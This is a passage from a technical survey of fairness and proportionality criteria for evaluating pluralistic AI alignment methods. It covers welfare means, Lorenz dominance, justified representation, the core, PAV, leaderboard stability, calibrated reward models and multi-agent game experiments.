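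Splitting a group can also change the winner. If group 3 has two equal halves and C gives them 0.90 and 0.30, its average for the group is still 0.60, but its minimum drops to 0.30. B then wins on the minimum if it gives both halves 0.55. A split can lower a method's minimum but never raise it, so worst-group scores from studies with different groupings are not comparable. Redrawing the groups can also change the equal-group average, though not the population-weighted average. For example, splitting group 1 into three identical parts raises A's equal-group average to 0.68 and B's to 0.67, which puts A ahead again.

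Evaluators must also choose whether to average over prompts before or after applying the criterion. For example, a method might give two equally large groups scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on half the prompts, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the rest. Averaging over prompts first gives each group 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. Taking the minimum on each prompt first gives an average of 0.1. A method that always gives both groups 0.4 therefore ranks lower if averaging comes first and higher if it comes second, and the same reversal happens with Nash welfare. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging first when people use a policy repeatedly, and applying the criterion first when a single use matters most. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also averages first, because its aim is long-run fairness. Averaging first suits a chatbot that people use every day, but not one-off advice on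 a serious decision.

### When the criteria cannot disagree

If one method gives every group at least as much satisfaction as another and gives some group more, it *Pareto-dominates* the other. No power mean can then rank it lower, although the two may tie on the minimum. This test doesn't depend on group weights or require scores to be comparable across groups, because it only compares each group's score under one method with the same group's score under the other. It rarely ranks one method above another when people want different things, and none of A, B and C Pareto-dominates another.

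A weaker condition from research on income inequality, *generalised Lorenz dominance*, settles more cases. Lorenz curves plot the share of income held by the poorest part of the population. Around 1970, Anthony Atkinson and Serge-Christophe Kolm showed how these curves can rank the welfare of different distributions of a fixed total (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, 1990). Anthony Shorrocks extended the method in 1983 to distributions with different totals.

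Consider a fourth method, D, which gives the three groups 0.60, 0.75 and 0.50. No other method Pareto-dominates it, because group 2 does best under D. The generalised Lorenz test works as follows:

1. For each method, sort the groups from least to most satisfied. The order can differ between methods. For D, it is group 3, group 1, group 2.
2. Multiply each group's score by its population share and keep a running total. For D, the totals are 0.050, 0.410 and 0.635.
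3. Plot the totals against the cumulative share of the population and join the points with straight lines, starting from zero. The curve ends at the method's average satisfaction.
4. Compare two methods wherever either curve has a corner. If one curve is never lower and is higher somewhere, that method dominates.

| Least satisfied share of users | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
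| 40% | 0.190 | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.230 |
| 70% | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.410 |
| 100% | 0.730 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.635 |

B is higher than D in every row, so B dominates D. The curves for A, B and C all cross one another. C is ahead of B only for the least satisfied 16% of users, and A is ahead of B only when the total covers more than 77% of users.

Two changes that most people would accept turn D into B. The first takes 0.05 from each person in group 2, the best-served group under D, and shares it among group 1, which is twice as large. The scores become 0.625, 0.70 and 0.50. This is a *Pigou–Dalton transfer*, which moves satisfaction from better-off to worse-off people without reversing their order. The second change raises group 1 to 0.70 and group 3 to 0.55. Any criterion under which such transfers never make the result worse and increases always make it better must rank B above D.

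Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, state the general result, the Kakwani–Shorrocks theorem. Suppose an evaluator applies an increasing, concave function to each person's score and averages the results. (Concave means that an extra unit adds at least as much for a badly served person as for a well-served one.) One method does at least as well as another under every such function exactly when its generalised Lorenz curve is nowhere lower. For positive scores, this covers every power mean with a finite p up to 1, and the minimum follows as the limit when p goes to minus infinity. The same ranking also holds under some criteria outside the family, such as *generalised Gini welfare*, which sorts the scores and gives the lowest ones the most weight. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* uses this criterion.

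The test requires stronger assumptions than Pareto dominance. It sorts and adds scores from different groups, so both the levels and the units of satisfaction must be comparable between people. It also assumes that each person counts equally, so an evaluator who wants to weight groups equally instead must redraw the curves with those weights.

If the curves cross, each method scores higher on some criteria in this broad class, but those may not be criteria that anyone uses. In *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, Bellù and Liberati (2005) compare five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 with five who have 4, 6, 8, 11 and 16. The curves cross, so the test can't rank the two distributions. Both average 9, and the second has higher Nash welfare and a higher minimum. A criterion that ranked the first higher would have to be unusual, such as one that ignores any income a person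 has above 12.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, apply the test to AI policies for planning transport networks. They call it Lorenz dominance, but it is the generalised version because they add up scores rather than shares of the total. They show that every policy that passes it also passes the Pareto test. In the example, all four methods pass the Pareto test and only D fails the Lorenz test, so an evaluator can drop D before choosing among the power-mean criteria.

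### Welfare is not the same as equality

An *inequality index* measures how much scores differ between people, regardless of how high they are. The simplest is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, which is 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.02 for C. A method E that gave everyone 0.09 would have no gap and would score best on any such index. But it would leave every group worse off than A, B or C does, so it would rank last under all the welfare criteria above.

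The Atkinson index shows how the two kinds of measure are related:

inequality = 1 − M(p) / average

so that

M(p) = average × (1 − inequality)

At p = 0, the index is 0.124 for A, 0.002 for B and almost zero for C. C ranks first on the index alone, but B ranks first once the average is included. The same caution against reporting an index alone applies to fairness indices in federated training, where each group's data stay with that group.

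Ordinary Lorenz curves also have this problem because they show shares of the total. Starting from incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, Bellù and Liberati cut the highest to 13. The ordinary curve improves because the other four people now have larger shares, even though nobody has gained and one person has lost. The generalised curve correctly falls. When they instead raise the middle income to 11, nobody loses and the generalised curve rises, but the ordinary curves before and after the change cross, so they don't rank the two distributions.

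*Levelling down* means closing a performance gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes how methods that enforce equal performance can do this without directly benefiting the worse-served group. An evaluator can detect it by checking whether any group's score rose when the gap narrowed.

Some people may still accept levelling down. In the last question of the US health survey, one programme gave the poorest fifth three extra years and the richest fifth seven, while the other gave the poorest two and the richest three. Of the 440 respondents in the analysis, 154 (35%) chose the second programme, which was worse for both groups. This result should be read with caution, because those 154 had chosen the same programme in all seven questions. Another 132 had always chosen the other one, and some of the people who never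 switched may not have been reading closely. An evaluator who does value equality for its own sake can report the index next to the average and each group's score, so that readers can see what is given up for equality.

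## Scoring methods by proportional representation

Proportional representation scores a method by how much of the output each group determines, whereas the average, the minimum and Nash welfare are based on how satisfied each group is. It therefore requires an output with parts that can be divided among the groups. The output can be a set (ten suggested answers), a sequence (a month of replies to the same community) or a distribution (the probabilities with which a model gives different answers to one prompt).

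An evaluator can sometimes treat a single response in the same way. If the response presents several views, the evaluator can check those views as a set. If the model chose the response at random, the evaluator can check the probabilities, although each user still sees only one result. Otherwise the criterion is very weak, because the formal requirements below, when applied to a set of one, rule out a response only if nobody likes it and another response would please everybody.

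### Justified representation and the core

The main definitions of proportional representation come from research on electing committees. Each of n users approves some of the possible outputs, and the method selects k outputs. A user's satisfaction is the number of selected outputs they approve. A group needs n/k members to claim one output, which is ten people if there are 100 users and the method selects ten outputs.

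*Justified representation*, which Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, introduced, protects such a group from getting nothing. Write Aᵢ for the outputs that user i approves and W for the selected set. W violates the requirement if there is a group S such that

|S| ≥ n/k, all members of S approve some output in common, and |Aᵢ ∩ W| = 0 for every i in S

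*Extended justified representation* (EJR) gives larger groups larger claims. If a group is big enough to claim ℓ outputs and its members agree on ℓ of them, at least one member must approve ℓ of the selected outputs:

if |S| ≥ ℓn/k and all members of S approve the same ℓ outputs, then |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ for some i in S

The rule can protect more than one member of a group because it also applies to every smaller group within it. If the group is still large enough without the satisfied member, another member must be satisfied too.

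The *core* doesn't require the members to agree on the same outputs. It lets any group propose a smaller set T of its own, in proportion to its size. W is in the core if there is no S and T such that

|T|/k ≤ |S|/n and |Aᵢ ∩ T| > |Aᵢ ∩ W| for every i in S

Suppose 100 users form groups of 60, 30 and 10, each user approves only their own group's outputs, and a method selects ten.

| Outputs for groups 1, 2 and 3 | Justified representation | EJR | Core |
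|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| 8, 1, 1 | passes | fails | fails |
| 6, 3, 1 | passes | passes | passes |

An evaluator can't check every group directly, since 100 users form more than 10³⁰ of them. A slightly stronger requirement called EJR+ is much easier to test. Using the definition in Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

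1. Take an output that the method left out and list the users who approve it.
2. For each ℓ from 1 to k, count the listed users who approve fewer than ℓ of the selected outputs.
3. If the count is at least ℓn/k, the set fails.
4. Repeat for every other output that the method left out.

In the second row of the table, all 30 members of group 2 approve a left-out output but only one selected output. This exceeds the limit of 20 at ℓ = 2, so the set fails the test. Any set that passes also satisfies EJR.

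No known algorithm can quickly decide in every case whether a set is in the core. Becker and colleagues define a stronger requirement, core+, that a linear program can check. A set that passes is in the core, though a set that fails may still be in it. They also prove that a set satisfying core+ always exists and give an efficient algorithm for finding one. This settles a question that had been open for about a decade, and means that a method's violation of the core can't be excused on the grounds that a set in the core didn't exist or was too hard to find.

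All these tests require approval data, so an evaluator who has ratings must choose a cut-off for approval, such as 4 out of 5, and should check whether a different cut-off changes the result.

### Dividing responses between groups of 60%, 30% and 10%

Suppose a model gives one response at a time, and each response pleases only one of the three groups. That group's members get a satisfaction of 1, and everyone else gets 0. The method sets only the share xⱼ of responses that pleases each group j, so xⱼ is also that group's average satisfaction.

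| Method | Shares for groups 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Weighted Nash welfare | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the largest group | 1, 0, 0 | **0.60** | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional shares | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | **0.41** | 0.10 |
| Equal shares | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.33** |

The average for proportional shares is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Moving responses from a smaller group to the largest raises the average, so it is highest when the majority gets every response. The minimum is highest when all groups get equal shares, whatever their sizes.

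Nash welfare with population weights picks exactly the proportional shares, and not just among these three methods. Maximising it is the same as maximising its logarithm,

w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃, where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1

Giving group j slightly more responses raises this sum at a rate of wⱼ/xⱼ. If the rate were higher for one group than for another, moving responses from the second group to the first would raise the sum, so at the maximum wⱼ/xⱼ is the same for every group. The weights and the shares both add up to 1, so xⱼ = wⱼ. The logarithm is concave, so there is no other maximum.

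For any power mean with p below 1, the same argument gives each group a share of responses proportional to wⱼ^(1/(1−p)). At p = ½ the groups get about 78%, 20% and 2% of responses, and at p = −1 they get 47%, 33% and 19%. Only p = 0 (Nash welfare) gives shares that match the groups' shares of the population.

Maximizing Nash welfare still gives proportional shares if the units of utility change, but not if the zero point does. If an unsuitable response were still worth 0.2 to everyone, the shares would be 75%, 25% and 0%, and the smallest group would never get a response meant for it. Weighting the groups equally gives equal shares instead of proportional ones.

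Small sets cause another difference. With five outputs, Nash welfare must give every group at least one to avoid a product of zero, so it chooses 3, 1 and 1. Group 3 then has a fifth of the outputs with a tenth of the users. *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, avoids this. It gives a user with m approved outputs a score of

1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m

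and selects the set with the highest total. The score grows roughly like a logarithm, so PAV behaves like Nash welfare when sets are large, but a user with no approved outputs just adds nothing. With ten outputs it selects 6, 3 and 1. With five, it gives group 3 none, and 4, 1, 0 ties with 3, 2, 0. Aziz and colleagues prove that PAV always satisfies EJR.

### What satisfaction totals leave out

When groups approve some of the same outputs, equal satisfaction and equal influence can require selecting different sets. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) gives an example with six users and 12 outputs to select. Users 1, 2 and 3 all approve the same three outputs, and each also approves one that nobody else approves. Users 4, 5 and 6 each approve three outputs that nobody else approves.

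| Selected set | Satisfaction of users 1–3 | Satisfaction of users 4–6 | Outputs for each half | Average | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 4 each | 2 each | 6 and 6 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Equal satisfaction | 3 each | 3 each | 3 and 9 | 3 | 3 |

The second set has higher Nash welfare and a higher minimum than the first, and the averages are equal. But the second set isn't in the core. The first three users are half the population, so they can claim six outputs, and the six that they approve would give each of them 4. Every set in the core gives some users more than others, even though an equal division is available. Peters and Skowron conclude that the core mainly tests stability and only secondarily fairness, because it gives more to groups that are easy to please.

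Peters and Skowron's main results concern *welfarist* rules, which choose between sets of a fixed size using only the satisfaction profile. The power means and PAV are all welfarist. They prove that no welfarist rule can always select a set in the core, and that none can always satisfy *laminar proportionality*, which applies to populations that divide neatly into groups and subgroups. Laminar proportionality requires a method to first select the outputs that everyone approves, then split the rest between groups by size.

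The second proof uses two populations of eight users each, with 20 outputs to select. In the first population, each half has two outputs that all four members approve, and two members approve each of its other outputs. In the second, the first half has six outputs that all four members approve, while the second half has none. The table shows how many outputs each half gets under two satisfaction profiles that are possible in both populations.

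| Population | Everyone approves 6 outputs | First half approves 7, second half 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 and 10 | 12 and 8 |
| Second | 6 and 14 | 10 and 10 |

Laminar proportionality requires a 10–10 split in both cases, which means the left-hand profile in the first population and the right-hand profile in the second. Because the two available profiles are the same in both populations, a welfarist rule must make the same choice each time and will choose wrongly in one population. The evaluator can't tell from the satisfaction table alone whether influence was proportional, and so also has to record which outputs the method selected and who approved each one.

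A third result concerns *priceability*. Each user gets the same budget of imaginary money to spend on outputs they approve, and every output has the same price. A set is priceable if the users can pay for all of it and the supporters of any other output don't together have more than its price left unspent. A linear program can check whether a set is priceable. No welfarist rule that respects Pareto dominance always selects a priceable set.

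Proportional approval voting (PAV) is a welfarist rule that satisfies extended justified representation (EJR). Under PAV, no group can use its share of the outputs to more than double every member's satisfaction. Peters and Skowron prove that no rule can guarantee a factor below two if it makes every possible Pigou–Dalton transfer, which shifts satisfaction from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

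PAV can also count a shared output against a minority. In an example that Edvard Phragmén published in 1899, five seats are to be filled, 3,000 voters support one party, 1,000 support another, and everyone approves one extra candidate. A proportional result would include the shared candidate, three from the larger party and one from the smaller, for a PAV score of 7,750. PAV instead gives the larger party all four remaining seats, for a score of 7,850. (The paper prints 7,750 for both.) Nash welfare is slightly higher for the proportional result, at 3.36 to 3.34. PAV could likewise give the highest score to an AI answer that makes one point everyone welcomes and then four points for the majority.

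These impossibility results assume a fixed number of outputs. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) lets the number vary and subtracts n/k from the PAV score for each output, so an output must raise the PAV score by enough to offset this penalty. The resulting set can always be extended to a priceable set of k outputs and, in populations that divide neatly, to a laminar proportional one. In one example with 11 users and up to three outputs, PAV selects three outputs, while the new rule selects only one, which nine users approve. A variable number suits an assistant that has to decide how many viewpoints to present.

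### Pluralistic leaderboards

The top of a leaderboard is also a set that people choose from. LMArena, a public website, ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. It fits the *Bradley–Terry model*, which reward models also use, to the votes and gives each language model one quality score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies whether the top of such a ranking represents its users.

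One example has six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equally large groups have ten different rankings, all of which put a, b or c first and f fourth. Every pairwise vote splits the same way in both populations, so both have an alphabetical Bradley–Terry ranking. The top three models, a, b and c, include every user's favourite in the second population, but they are the three that 40% of users in the first like least.

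To detect this, Haghtalab and colleagues use a requirement called *local stability*. A set of k models is locally stable if no excluded model is preferred to everything in the set by more than 1/k of users. The size of a violation is the *stability ratio*:

γ = k × the largest share of users who prefer one excluded model to the whole set

A ranking passes if its ratio is at most 1 at every k. In the first population, the alphabetical ranking has a ratio of 0.8 for the top two, 1.2 for the top three and 2.0 for the top five, so it fails. Moving f up to third place would make it pass at every k.

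Pairwise totals are the same in both populations, so the paper's main algorithm asks each user for several comparisons and proceeds as follows:

1. Reserve about half of the k places for the first round, half of the remainder for the second, and so on.
2. In each round, find a lottery over small sets of models that is approximately stable for the users who are still unsatisfied.
3. From the sets in the lottery, add the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if they like this set at least as much as a random draw from the lottery at least about a quarter of the time.
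4. Remove the satisfied users and repeat.

The number of places halves each round, but the share of unsatisfied users falls to about a quarter of its previous value, so the later rounds can weaken the guarantee only slightly. To produce a ranking, a second algorithm runs this procedure for sets of one, two, four, eight and so on, and lists the models in the order they first appear. A third algorithm adds one model at a time for the users who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in the experiments.

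The proven guarantee is weak. It limits the stability ratio to slightly over 16 for a set and to about 64 for a ranking built from sets of doubling size. The ratio can never exceed k, so the ranking bound rules out nothing on a leaderboard of 20 models. At this scale, the case for the algorithms depends on simulations.

The main simulation uses LMArena votes on 20 leading models. Haghtalab and colleagues created one type of user for each of the 20 largest prompt categories and weighted each type by the number of votes in its category. Users' rankings vary randomly around their category's Bradley–Terry ranking, and a parameter φ sets how much they vary.

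| Variation within categories (φ) | Where the Bradley–Terry ranking fails | Where the two new rankings fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | top 4 and top 5 | nowhere |
| 0.5 | top 5 | nowhere |
| 0.9 | nowhere | nowhere |

At φ = 0.9, users' rankings are so varied that no large group agrees on an excluded model.

The appendix to a January 2026 preprint by Haghtalab and colleagues shows where the violations come from. Two categories with 30% of the total weight rank gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 first, but Bradley–Terry ranks it sixth. If users didn't vary within categories, the stability ratio would be about 1.2 for the top four and 1.5 for the top five. The model probably places low because Bradley–Terry ranks like the Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey.

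The ratio makes this violation look worse than it is. The second choices in those two categories are gemini-2.5-pro and chatgpt-4o-latest, which Bradley–Terry ranks first and second, so most of the affected users would find their second-favourite model in the top two. In the six-model example, the ratio was only 1.2, but 40% of users were left with their three least favourite models. Local stability uses only the order of preferences, so an evaluator should also report how high the affected users rank the best model available to them.

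The simulation also treats each prompt category as a separate type of user, whereas real people ask about many things. Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run their algorithms on the recorded votes because the algorithms select which models each user compares next, which requires a lot of new data. In one run described in the preprint, the second algorithm sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 comparisons each, and the third sampled 74,150, with a median of five.

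Local stability is also weaker than full proportionality. It entitles a large group to only one model that its members like, however large the group is. In their preprint, Haghtalab and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, which entitles larger groups to more models. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can check whether a set of k models meets this requirement if users rank only k models at a time.

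### Pairwise calibration of reward models

Some pluralistic methods train several reward models and then a separate policy for each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a test for whether such a collection reflects the population. It is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. Reward models can have different weights, and the error is

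the average of (share of reward models − share of people)² over prompts and pairs of responses

If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a single reward model that scores that response higher has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on that pair. If two of three equally weighted models score it higher, the error is (2/3 − 0.7)², or about 0.001. The evaluator needs several people to judge each pair, but doesn't need to know who cast each vote or define groups in advance.

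Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, regardless of population size. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard, so they train reward models one at a time, each to correct the remaining error. On four datasets, three with human judgements and one with model-generated scores, two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve by always siding with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

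Measured errors include noise from the small number of judges. If 60% of people prefer a response and four judges vote, even a perfectly calibrated collection has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. Errors from datasets with different numbers of judges per pair are therefore not directly comparable.

A collection of reward models can score perfectly and still be badly unrepresentative. Suppose the six models of the leaderboard example, a to f, are responses instead. One reward model, with a weight of 60%, ranks them alphabetically, and a second, with a weight of 40%, ranks them in reverse. This collection is perfectly calibrated for both populations. Yet the policy trained on the second reward model would favour f, which everyone in the second population ranks fourth. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't guarantee accurate shares of first choices.

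The test also covers the reward models, not the policies trained on them, so an evaluator still has to check the responses users receive. Halpern and colleagues describe how to use the policies for Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. The weights become shares of the responses only in the distributional version, which picks a policy at random according to the weights.

### Unacceptable views and mismatched answers

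Critics can object that proportional output includes views that no user should be shown. If 10% of users want a false medical claim confirmed, a strictly proportional model would confirm it in 10% of its answers. The usual reply is to exclude unacceptable outputs first and apply the criterion to the rest. Justified representation and the core allow this, because a group can only claim outputs from the permitted list. The exclusion rule needs its own justification, since proportionality doesn't determine which views to exclude.

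Excluding outputs creates a problem for Nash welfare. If no permitted output suits group 3, its satisfaction is 0 under every method, so the product and the minimum of the groups' satisfactions are always 0. The evaluator has to leave group 3 out of the formula, and Nash welfare then divides the responses 2:1 between groups 1 and 2.

An evaluation could also rely on group size to exclude harmful fringe views. With five outputs, justified representation protects only groups with at least 20% of users, so a fringe view isn't guaranteed representation. But a harmless view held by 10% of users isn't guaranteed representation either, and the fringe view could qualify if the number of outputs rises far enough.

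Halpern and colleagues suggest removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, and prove that this needn't raise the calibration error much. But disagreement measures how unpopular a view is, not how harmful. Their definition of an outlier also becomes less useful as people disagree more. On one of their datasets, MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person at least 37% of the time. If outliers must disagree at least three times as often as the best model, no reward model can be an outlier. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that apparently neutral answers can be framed in a biased way.

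Proportional output can also give a user an answer that suits someone else. In the example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, a randomly chosen user gets an unsuitable response 54% of the time, and a member of group 3 gets one 90% of the time. If the system knew each user's group and responded accordingly, everyone's satisfaction would be 1. Choosing at random is therefore a poor way to serve users whose preferences the system knows or could ask about.

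Showing a set avoids much of the problem, because each user can pick what suits them. With ten answers divided 6, 3 and 1, every user in the example has at least one suitable answer. Random selection makes more sense when variety itself is the aim. Halpern and colleagues recommend it for creative work such as stories and images, where models otherwise tend to repeat a few high-scoring responses. An evaluator should therefore test a method in the form people will use, scoring a set by what each user can find in it and a random response by what each user gets.

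## What experiments show about how often the criterion changes the winner

An invented example can show that the average, the minimum and Nash welfare may rank different methods first, but not how often this happens with real methods. The published evidence is limited and mixed. In a 2026 study of AI agents playing a game together, total return and Nash welfare gave different winners at every group size tested. In DeepMind's experiment with consensus statements, changing the welfare formula made no reliable difference. Few of these studies were designed to answer the question, and several use games or simulated voters instead of people rating a chatbot's answers.

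### A game with several winners

In the simulated game Clean Up, agents earn one point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing, so the group does well only if some agents clean anyway. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of three, five and seven agents to play it. Most agents maximised their own reward plus a term for how the others were doing. *Benevolent* agents gained when the others' average outcome rose, *weighted* agents weighted their own and the others' outcomes in a fixed ratio, and *inequity-averse* agents were penalised for being ahead of or behind the others. Some agents saw the others' true rewards, and the rest estimated them as what they themselves would have earned in the same position.

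In the five-agent case, the researchers tried 108 settings on three random seeds (starting points for training). They chose one setting by total return, which ranks methods the same way as the average, and one by Nash welfare. They then trained from scratch with each chosen setting on eight new seeds.

| Chosen by | Apples in total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
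| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The second setting yielded 4% fewer apples than the first but four times the Nash welfare. The two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning under the first setting and 51% under the second, which is fairly close to an equal share of 40%. The difference of 52 apples is well within the noise, since the 95% intervals are ±316 and ±93, but the difference in Nash welfare is larger than the noise.

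With seven agents, a different learner ranks first on each of three criteria. The table below shows these three learners, out of the eight that Mohamed and colleagues report for that group size.

| Learner | Apples in total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, sees true rewards | **2,609** ± 298 | 80 ± 16 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates rewards | 1,953 ± 174 | **199** ± 18 | 34 ± 14 |
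| Inequity-averse, estimates rewards | 1,069 ± 116 | 151 ± 16 | **116** ± 18 |

In every column, the winner's interval does not overlap the other two. Under the usual formula, the first learner would have a Nash welfare of zero because its poorest agents eat nothing. The researchers add 1 to each return before multiplying and subtract 1 at the end, which reduces the penalty for zero returns.

Across all the settings tested, the learner with the highest total return differed from the learner with the highest Nash welfare at all three group sizes. When only settings of one learner were compared, the two criteria gave different winners less often, in 18 of 63 cases in Clean Up and 15 of 126 in a second game, Escape Room.

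Some of these disagreements are probably noise. For the weighted learner with true rewards, Nash welfare and total return selected different settings on the three tuning seeds. On the new seeds, the setting selected by Nash welfare had slightly lower Nash welfare than the one selected by total return (61 against 65) but produced more apples (1,710 against 1,405), so the ranking reversed under both criteria.

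Escape Room has a simpler conflict. Three of its five agents must each lose a point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Learners that reached the best possible total, 17 per episode, had the same three agents hold the lever every time. When the researchers discounted the gains of agents that had been ahead in earlier episodes, the total fell to 13.1, but the lowest average return rose from −1 to 1.3 and Nash welfare from 6.96 to 7.50. Fixed roles therefore rank higher on total return, while sharing the roles ranks higher on the other two criteria.

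### When Nash welfare favours low production

In a third game, Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some uneaten. The table shows one learner at two settings and two baselines that give no weight to other agents' welfare.

| Learner (seven agents) | Apples in total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, estimates rewards, chosen by total return | 280 | 18.7 | 3.5 |
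| Weighted, estimates rewards, chosen by Nash welfare | 214 | 30.4 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary training | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| Control that only rescales an agent's own reward | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 |

Choosing by Nash welfare made this learner's agents more equal by cutting production to the level of ordinary training. Mohamed and colleagues call this the metric's failure mode, which is only partly fair, because someone who cares about the poorest agent could reasonably prefer about 31 apples each to a larger harvest that leaves one agent with 3.5. The weighted learner simply had no setting that was both productive and equal. The control did better on all three measures, so Nash welfare would have picked it if the choice had included every learner.

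The control uses no information about the other agents, yet it has the highest Nash welfare of any learner in the game. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method learned to take others into account.

The formula also hides harm, because it counts any negative return in this game as zero. Agents in Commons Harvest can fire a beam that takes 50 points off its target's score. Only the beam can make a total negative, and one benevolent learner averaged a total of −1,604. Its Nash welfare (15.0) was still higher than that of a learner with a total of 657 (5.6). Evaluators who use Nash welfare where losses are possible should check how the formula treats losses.

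### The best voting rule depends on p

Armstrong and Mattei ask which voting rule produces the most welfare when voters give only a ranking. They study *positional scoring rules*, which award points by rank. The Borda count lowers the points by the same amount at each rank, plurality gives a point only to first place, and veto gives a point to every place except last.

Suppose voters' utilities are independent of one another and no alternative is favoured in advance. Armstrong and Mattei prove that with many voters, a scoring rule is then the best of all voting rules at every finite p. The points for rank k are

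points(k) = the expected value of (u^p − 1)/p, or of log u when p = 0

where u is a voter's utility for the alternative they rank kth.

With three alternatives and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices have average utilities of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0, second place should earn 0.5 to maximize average utility, which gives the Borda count. Nash welfare depends on the logarithms of the utilities, which average −0.33, −0.83 and −1.83, so second place should earn 0.67.

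That difference can change the result. Suppose 54 of 100 voters rank the alternatives A, B, C and the other 46 rank them C, B, A.

| Aim | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 54 | 50 | 46 | A |
| Nash welfare | 54 | 67 | 46 | B |

As p falls further, the best rule gives second place almost as many points as first and approaches veto, provided utilities can't get arbitrarily close to zero. In simulations with 100 voters, 20 alternatives and 20,000 test elections, none of the standard rules was close to the best for every p and every type of population.

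The simulations show which rule wins more clearly than they show how much the choice of rule matters. They measure each rule's gain as a share of the welfare gap between a random winner and the best possible one. With independent voters, that gap shrinks as the electorate grows, because every alternative ends up with nearly the same welfare. A rule can therefore miss much of the possible gain and still leave voters only slightly worse off than the best alternative would.

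In two cases, the same rule does well at every p. The first case involves rules that pick the winner at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its points. Under the same assumptions about voters, the best of these rules picks one voter at random and elects their favourite. Electing that voter's second choice would make them worse off without helping anyone else on average, since the other voters' preferences are unrelated to theirs, so it would not raise any power mean.

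The second case comes from a simulation in which voters and alternatives are points in a cube and voters prefer alternatives that are closer to them. At every p, the Borda count was almost as good as the best rule found. This is probably because alternatives near the centre suit most voters fairly well and are far from only a few, so the same alternatives score well on both the average and the minimum.

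### Negotiating language models

In a 2024 benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues, six copies of a language model negotiate over a construction project. Each copy plays a party with its own secret score from 0 to 100 for every possible deal. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the tests on more models and also rated the deals by the sum, minimum and product of the six parties' scores.

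The minimum and the product mostly followed the sum. The paper shows this with curves for two models, one whose deals got worse over the 24 rounds and one whose deals improved. This is evidence that the stronger model wasn't raising the total by sacrificing one party. It doesn't show that the three measures would rank a full set of models the same way, because the paper doesn't report such a ranking.

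The benchmark's own success rates are slight evidence that they might not. One rate counts deals that at least five of the six parties would accept, including two with a veto, and the other counts deals that all six would accept. Over 20 games, Qwen2.5-72B reached 17 deals of the first kind and GPT-4o reached 15, but GPT-4o reached two of the second kind and Qwen2.5-72B reached none. These differences are too small to establish either ranking.

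The choice of game mattered much more. Mistral-Small reached an acceptable deal in 80% of the original games and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In another game from the same benchmark, Mistral-Small reached no acceptable deals, while GPT-4o mini again reached one 55% of the time.

### No reliable difference in consensus statements

The most direct test with human participants is an extra experiment by Bakker and colleagues in 2022. From each group's 16 drafts, their system picked the consensus statements with the highest average, highest product and highest minimum of the members' predicted agreement. Group members then rated these statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers applied all three formulas to the ratings to score the statements.

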